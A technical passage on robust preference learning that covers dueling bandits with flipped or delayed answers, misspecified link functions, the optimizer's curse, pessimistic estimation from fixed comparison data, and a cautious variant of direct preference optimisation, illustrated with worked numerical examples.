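The rate √(K/M) + ω in the abstract leaves out the regret from learning where actions lead. To account for it, Shi and colleagues' theorem for weighted sums adds √(H²D³K), where H is the number of steps per episode and D is the number of features that describe the transitions. Adding sources doesn't reduce this term, because they all judge the same episode. Even with H = D = 1, the term is 100, which raises the total from 60 to 160. With H = 5 and D = 10, it is about 15,800, which is more than the largest possible regret.

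### Flipped answers

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees both the displayed pair and the true answer, and may flip up to C answers in T rounds. This limit is closely related to the imperfection budget, because a source that is off by 0.1 in each of 100 episodes gives the answers an honest source would give if someone flipped about ten of them.

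The algorithm of Di and colleagues applies the weights of He and colleagues to the librarian's problem. The extra margin for a pair is hC × q, and with a suitable threshold it is no larger than the margin for noise. The regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, and Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better for every link function. With ten features and utility differences of up to 4 under a logistic link, d/κ is about 570. One flipped answer can add far more to the bound than any single round could lose, because it may distort many later choices.

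For the logistic link, Di and colleagues remove κ from the term that grows with √T by estimating the slope separately for each pair. κ remains in the term for flipped answers, because the adversary can wait for pairs where the slope is small. Their matching lower bound uses a link with slope κ even at a tie, so it doesn't show that κ must appear in that term for the logistic link.

Answers may also arrive late. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, proves a regret bound of order d(√T + C + √Λ) when an adversary can flip C answers and delay answers by a total of Λ rounds. If T is 10,000 and each answer is one round late, the delays add as much to the bound as 100 flipped answers. The algorithm needs limits on C and Λ to set its weights.

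For numerical rewards, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a harder problem in which the true rewards also change adversarially. The earlier regret bound for this problem was √(d³T) + dC, and it was unknown whether the first term could be reduced to d√T.

### A fixed share of wrong answers

If a fixed share ε of all K answers is wrong, the error budget is εK, which grows with the number of answers. Collecting more answers then can't bring the average loss to zero, and whether any margin can make the upper estimates valid again depends on where the errors are.

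If at most 5% of the answers about each pair are wrong, the error-free win rate is within 5 percentage points of the observed one, apart from noise. Under a logistic link, an observed rate of 50% then gives a margin of about 0.2 on the utility difference. At an observed rate of 96%, the error-free rate could be 100%, so the utility difference has no finite upper estimate unless the analyst already knows a limit on it. If the 5% limit applies only to the dataset as a whole, the errors could all fall on one pair. In a dataset of 10,000 answers, that is enough to replace every answer about a pair that came up 500 times, and the only valid interval for that pair is the full range of possible utility differences.

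Random flips at a known rate e are easier to handle, because the analyst can correct the win rate for them. The honest win rate is (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.1, an observed rate of 68.4% implies an honest rate of 73%, and the correction multiplies the noise margin by 1/(1 − 2e), or 1.25. The correction requires the right e, and it doesn't work for errors that depend on the options.

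*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) allows an adversary to corrupt a share ε of a fixed dataset, including the recordings. It handles this corruption with confidence sets and a cautious choice of policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) instead adds a separate error term to the utility difference in each comparison and assumes most of these terms are zero. This assumption suits occasional large mistakes better than a bias that affects every answer. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) notes that the second method's guarantee covers the error in the estimated rewards, but not the resulting policy's loss.

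### A wrong link function

An analyst may assume the wrong link function rather than treat it as unknown, for example by using a logistic link for people whose choices follow a Gaussian one. With suitable scaling, the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere. Treating this difference as bias gives a budget of at most 100 over 10,000 episodes.

For utility differences of up to 4, dividing 0.01 by the slope bound gives a margin of about 0.56. Adding this margin makes the upper estimates valid again if the analyst also limits the estimated differences to 4. More answers don't reduce the margin. For learning from numerical rewards, He and colleagues treat a model that may be off by ε in each of K rounds as corruption of C = Kε. Their bound then becomes d√K + dKε. Other methods reduce the second term to √d × Kε, which still grows in proportion to K.

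The harm from using the wrong link depends on the decision. If the analyst compares every sure option with the same reference, any increasing link puts the options in the right order, so he still picks the best one. The errors matter when he uses the sizes of the utility differences between options, as in choices between lotteries, or when he fits feature weights to pairs with both large and small differences.

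In other cases no link is right. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a score for such cases, chosen by least squares so that differences in score are as close as possible to the observed log-odds. For the family's cycle of kitchen arrangements, the log-odds are 0.405 for A over B, 0.847 for B over C and 1.386 for C over A, and the closest scores are −0.327 for A, 0.147 for B and 0.180 for C. These scores put C slightly ahead of B, although the family prefers B to C 70% of the time. With enough answers, the intervals around the scores become arbitrarily narrow, but widening them by any margin would not make them valid, because there are no true utilities for them to contain.

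*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees for preference learning that include an extra term for this kind of misfit. The term vanishes if the Bradley-Terry model is right and the class of reward functions contains the true one. Otherwise, no amount of data removes it.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes learning the link along with the scores by fitting an increasing curve made of straight segments to the observed choices, so the analyst doesn't have to pick a shape in advance. This can correct a wrong curve, but the scores still won't fit the family's cycle.

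## Choosing from a fixed set of past comparisons

The tidying robot lost so much because its estimate for the better method was too low and it never tried that method again. An overestimate would have done less harm, since the robot would have kept using the method and collected answers that corrected the estimate. But someone who has to choose from old records is especially likely to pick an option she has overestimated, and she can't ask more questions to correct the mistake.

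### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the library's website no longer collects comparisons, and the librarian has to pick one of 100 novels for a reading group. If all the novels have the same utility and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation s, the highest of the 100 errors is about 2.5s on average. The novel with the highest estimate therefore looks about 2.5s better than it is, on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if each estimate is right on average.

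The librarian loses nothing here because the novels are equally good. But suppose he also knows of another novel that is better than all of them by exactly s. The highest of the 100 estimates will exceed that novel's utility in all but about three of every 100 million cases, so picking the highest estimate almost always loses s.

A cautious librarian might subtract a margin of 1.645s from each estimate, which gives a lower estimate that is valid 95% of the time for any one novel. For the novel with the highest estimate, the lower estimate is valid only if none of the 100 errors exceeds 1.645s, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Adding 1.645s instead gives an upper estimate, which fails for that novel only if all 100 errors are below −1.645s. This will never happen in practice.

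The cautious choice needs a valid lower estimate only for the chosen option, but the librarian uses the estimates to choose it, so 95% validity for each novel separately isn't enough. He can instead make all 100 lower estimates valid at once with probability 0.95 by making each valid with probability 0.9995. This raises the margin from about 1.6s to 3.3s. For 10,000 novels it would be 4.4s. He would still pass over the novel he knows to be better 34% of the time with the 1.6s margin, compared with about 0.1% of the time with the 3.3s margin.

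He could also split the old answers in half, choose a novel using one half and estimate its utility from the other. The selection doesn't affect the second estimate, so the ordinary margin applies, but halving the data raises the standard deviation to √2 × s and the margin to 2.3s. This helps him decide whether the chosen novel is worth its price, but he has chosen it using noisier estimates.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment instead. If the utilities of novels in general have mean m and standard deviation t, the adjusted estimate is

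m + (t²/(t² + s²)) × (estimate − m).

When t equals s, this adjustment halves the distance between the estimate and the mean. If the assumed distribution is right, the chosen novel is worth its adjusted estimate on average. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking when all the errors are equally large, but when they differ, it moves the least reliable estimates the most. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out.

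### Small errors on the recorded pairs

Comparison data usually make some estimates far less reliable than others. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this problem for utilities that are weighted sums of d features, u(x) = w·φ(x), and answers that follow a logistic link. The analyst estimates the weights from n recorded comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing the ŵ of length at most S that makes the recorded answers most probable.

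Let Σ be the average of ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ over the recorded pairs, where Δᵢ is the feature difference in pair i. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ r, where r = C√((d + ln(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λS²).

C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that can be zero if the comparisons cover every relevant direction. (As printed, the result computes the slope bound κ for utility differences of up to S times the length of the longest feature vector. Two options can differ by twice that, which is the range the proof uses.)

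The proof compares the likelihood at ŵ with the likelihood at the true weights. Randomness in the answers can give the wrong weights a higher likelihood than the true ones, but its total effect is of order √(d/n). The likelihood also has downward curvature of at least κ in the directions that the comparisons cover, so ŵ can be only a limited distance from the true weights in those directions.

When λ = 0, the left side of the bound is the root-mean-square error of the estimated utility gaps on the recorded pairs, which Ge and colleagues also bound. An error in the weights affects this average only to the extent that the recorded pairs differ in the direction of the error, so the average can be tiny even when one weight is badly wrong.

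### Four novels and one unlucky answer

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four options, which we can treat as novels. Each is long or short, and illustrated or plain. Being long has a weight of −1 and being illustrated a weight of 0.1, so the short illustrated novel is best. (A third feature, which none of the options has, only makes the weights sum to zero.) Visitors chose between the two long novels in all but one of the n recorded comparisons, and between the two plain novels in the other.

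This one visitor has a 27% chance of preferring the long novel. If that happens, the only evidence about length favours long novels, and maximum likelihood sets the weight on length as high as the limit on the weights allows. With a limit of 2 and 10,000 comparisons, the fitted weight is about 1.36 instead of −1. The librarian then picks the long illustrated novel and loses 1. His expected loss is about 0.27, and it doesn't shrink no matter how many more visitors compare the two long novels. Yet the wrong weight adds only about 0.024 to the root-mean-square error on the recorded pairs, because it affects only one of the 10,000 pairs.

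### The cautious estimator

Zhu and colleagues' alternative, pessimistic maximum likelihood, starts with the same fitted weights. It builds a confidence ellipsoid of radius r around them, like the one for dueling bandits, and scores each option by its lowest possible lead over a reference v:

L(x) = ŵ·(φ(x) − v) − r × q(x), where q(x) = √((φ(x) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(x) − v)).

The option with the highest L is chosen. The reference v is a feature vector that the analyst fixes beforehand, because comparisons can't determine the level of utility. Without v, a feature that all the options share could make q arbitrarily large.

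To bound the loss, let b be the best option and c the chosen one, and suppose the ellipsoid contains w. As for any cautious choice, the loss is then at most the true lead of b over the reference minus L(b). The true lead of b exceeds its fitted lead by at most r × q(b), and L(b) is below the fitted lead by r × q(b). Adding the two amounts gives

u(b) − u(c) ≤ 2r × q(b).

All the lower estimates are valid whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights, so selection requires no separate correction. The margin depends on the number of features, not the number of options. If the errors in the weights are normal, a margin of 4.3 standard errors covers every option that ten features can describe, while a margin of 3.3 covers 100 unrelated novels.

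### Coverage depends on the reference

The quantity q(b) measures coverage, meaning how well the data distinguish the best option from the reference. A small q(b) means good coverage. If q(b) stays bounded as the data grow, the loss bound shrinks like 1/√n, however poorly the data cover the other options.

The table covers the earlier case in which the one visitor preferred the long novel, with n = 10,000. It uses a radius of 0.05, which is smaller than the proof requires but large enough to contain the true weights here. The fitted weight on illustrations is 0.1, and λ is zero.

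| Novel | True utility | Fitted utility | Lower estimate of lead over short plain | Lower estimate of lead over long plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, illustrated | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.54 | 0.05 |
| Long, plain | −1 | 1.36 | −3.64 | 0 |
| Short, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6.36 |
| Short, illustrated | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −6.26 |

If the reference is the short plain novel, the librarian picks the short illustrated one, which is best. The two differ only in illustrations, whose value can be estimated from thousands of comparisons between the two long novels, so q(b) is about 1 and the loss bound is 0.1. If the reference is the long plain novel, he picks the long illustrated one and loses 1. The best novel differs from this reference in length, which only one comparison covers, so q(b) is about 100 and the bound is 10. The bound doesn't improve as n grows, because r shrinks like 1/√n while q(b) grows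 like √n.

All the lower estimates in both columns are valid. Validity alone doesn't protect the librarian if the best option is poorly covered.

Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. Here that is the long plain novel, which appears in every comparison, so their rule of thumb gives the bad result. The short plain novel isn't always a safe reference either. If readers liked length as much as they dislike it here, the answers could be the same, and the librarian would lose 1 by picking the short illustrated novel. The records contain almost no information about length, so his choice between long and short depends on the reference.

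Zhu and colleagues also simulated their example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. As the number of comparisons grew, the loss from the cautious choice approached zero. Choosing by the fitted utility kept failing, even though the error on the recorded pairs fell. They prove that if q(b) is at most Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below order Λ√(d/n). The cautious estimator therefore has the best possible rate, apart from constants and the slope bound.

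These results extend to rules that choose an option in each of many situations. The lower estimate then applies to the rule's average utility, and the data must cover the average features of the best rule. The results also extend to rankings of K options. Fitting the full ranking is asymptotically more precise than splitting it into pairs, but both approaches lead to good cautious choices.

The guarantee is weaker for utilities that aren't weighted sums, because Zhu and colleagues' error bound then includes a term for the utility function's curvature that more data doesn't remove. They also acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls such methods unimplementable because they require confidence sets for rewards and, in tasks with several steps, for the effects of actions.

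### Direct preference optimisation

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) try to choose cautiously without a confidence ellipsoid. They work with language models, where an option is a response to a prompt and the decision is how probable to make each response.

Developers usually want high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, the model they started with. They subtract a penalty for the distance, multiplied by a strength μ (usually written β). The best policy for a reward function r then makes each response's probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/μ), where π_ref is its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

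r = μ × ln(π/π_ref) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore skips the reward model and adjusts the probabilities π until the implied reward differences fit the comparisons. If μ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of one response while halving that of another, the implied reward difference between them shifts by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, in favour of the first.

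DPO has the same weakness as choosing by fitted utility. A response that won its only comparison can get a very high implied reward. Developers call the result over-optimisation, where the fit to the comparisons keeps improving while the responses get worse.

The new method, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into several parts of equal size, and train a separate DPO-style model on each.
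2. During training, shift the link function so that a response needs a smaller lead to explain the same win rate. The theory sets the shift so that 8 wins out of 10 count as 8 out of 12, which lowers the implied lead from 1.39 to 0.69.
3. Measure each model's implied rewards relative to the average for the same prompt's responses in the other parts of the data. This removes the unknown constant.
4. Give each response the lowest reward that any model assigns to it, and compute the best policy for those rewards.

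In effect, the final policy makes each response's probability proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, after the adjustment in step 3. Suppose three models give response A probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, response B 0.3 each, and response C 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. A has the highest average probability, 0.4. But if step 3 changes nothing, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, so PEPO chooses B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each.

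To sample from this policy, PEPO draws a response from one model and keeps it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the model it was drawn from. Otherwise it draws again. In the example this takes two draws on average, and it takes more when the models disagree more.

### What PEPO guarantees

Earlier cautious versions of DPO require information about how the recorded responses were produced. One, χ²PO, assumes that they came from the reference model. Another, DPO+SFT, requires a known model whose responses the data cover well. But developers often train small models on responses from larger commercial models whose probabilities they can't see. They can use PEPO without knowing those probabilities or how well the data cover the best policy.

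Barla and colleagues' guarantee covers the case where prompts and responses can be listed in a table. With X prompts, A responses per prompt, rewards up to R and N comparisons, the loss relative to any chosen policy is at most of order

√(C* × e^R × X × A² × ln(1/δ) / N),

ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R. The loss includes the penalty for distance from the reference model. When that penalty is strong, a second bound shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N.

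The coefficient C* measures coverage. If the policy always gives one response to each prompt, and that response makes up 10% of the recorded responses to the prompt, C* is 10. At 1%, it is 100. If the response never appears, the guarantee doesn't apply. PEPO's guarantee would therefore not apply to the short illustrated novel, which appears in no comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues' method can estimate its utility from its features. The known bounds for ordinary DPO depend instead on the worst coverage of any policy, including bad ones.

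The number of comparisons required can still be very large. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, C* = 10 and rewards of up to 5, achieving a loss of 0.1 requires about 1.5 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires 43 separate models in this case at 95% confidence.

The proof that the estimates are low enough appears to have a gap. It sets every response's lead over every other response to its lowered value. In the example above, A's lead over B would be 0.69 and B's lead over A would be −1.61. But within one model, each of these leads must be the negative of the other, so both values can't be right. Taking the lowest value across models still pushes the estimates down, so the proof may well be fixable.

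### Experiments with small and large problems

Barla and colleagues first compared the methods on a problem with three responses, where the second was best and made up 93% of the data. When the reference model had the same distribution as the data, PEPO and χ²PO outperformed DPO. They then used a reference model that chose the third response 99.95% of the time. χ²PO rejected the best response because it treated a low probability under the reference model as a sign of uncertainty. DPO also failed because it overestimated responses that were rare in the data. PEPO found the best response once it had enough data.

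In larger tests with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off if it used enough models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best win rates were 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, respectively. The standard errors were between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

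These figures are probably a little too high for every method because they come from whichever pass had the highest win rate, and that pass may have scored highest partly by chance, as with the librarian's best-looking novel. Another language model judged the responses, and all the training runs used a single random seed.

The tests also used a simplified version of PEPO, with two to four models and a constant shift. It combines the models token by token instead of comparing whole responses. One evaluation took about 80 hours with exact sampling and about an hour and a quarter with the simplified version. Exact sampling was slow because the models came to agree so rarely that PEPO rejected nearly every draw. Adding more models doesn't always help, since each then learns from less data. In a separate simulation with 20 responses, three models worked best.

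### Does caution favour familiar options?

A cautious chooser can miss a better option by continuing to pick what the records already cover. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* describes when this happens. Suppose some options are good and the rest are bad, and the records cover only some of them well. If the well-covered options include a good one but no bad ones, the cautious choice is good, while the optimistic choice tends to be a bad option that the records barely cover. If the well-covered options are all the bad ones and none of the good ones, the cautious choice is bad and the optimistic choice is good.

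The second situation is rarer if coverage is random. When the records cover a random 3 of 10 options, the bound on the cautious choice's loss is smaller than the bound on the optimistic choice's loss with probability at least 1 − 1/120, or about 99%. With two options, of which the records cover one, this guaranteed probability falls to 50%. These results compare bounds, not actual losses, although the paper's simulations also favor the cautious choice. The paper also proves that any method that does as well as possible on one problem does arbitrarily worse on some other problem than the best method for that problem.

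Records are rarely random, though. If the librarian's website showed mainly novels that the staff admired, caution will usually lead him to a good choice. If it showed whatever was cheapest, the best novels may be ones that visitors never compared. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) argues, for the same reason, that DPO's penalty for moving away from the recorded behaviour is too conservative when that behaviour was poor.

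That penalty applies to options that are unlike the reference model, even when there is plenty of evidence that they are good, which is why χ²PO rejected a response that made up 93% of the data. Zhu and colleagues' method, by contrast, penalizes only uncertainty, and it can pick the short illustrated novel, which nobody had compared with anything, over two that visitors had compared thousands of times.

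Whether the remaining preference for well-covered options is a mistake depends on what the unfamiliar ones are usually like. Suppose the librarian knows that a familiar novel has utility 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The lower estimate for the unfamiliar novel is about 0.41, so the cautious choice is the familiar one. If unfamiliar novels average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bayesian estimate is 0.63, and the cautious choice gives up 0.13 in utility on average. If they average 0.3 with the same standard deviation, the Bayesian estimate is 0.36, and he should take the familiar novel.
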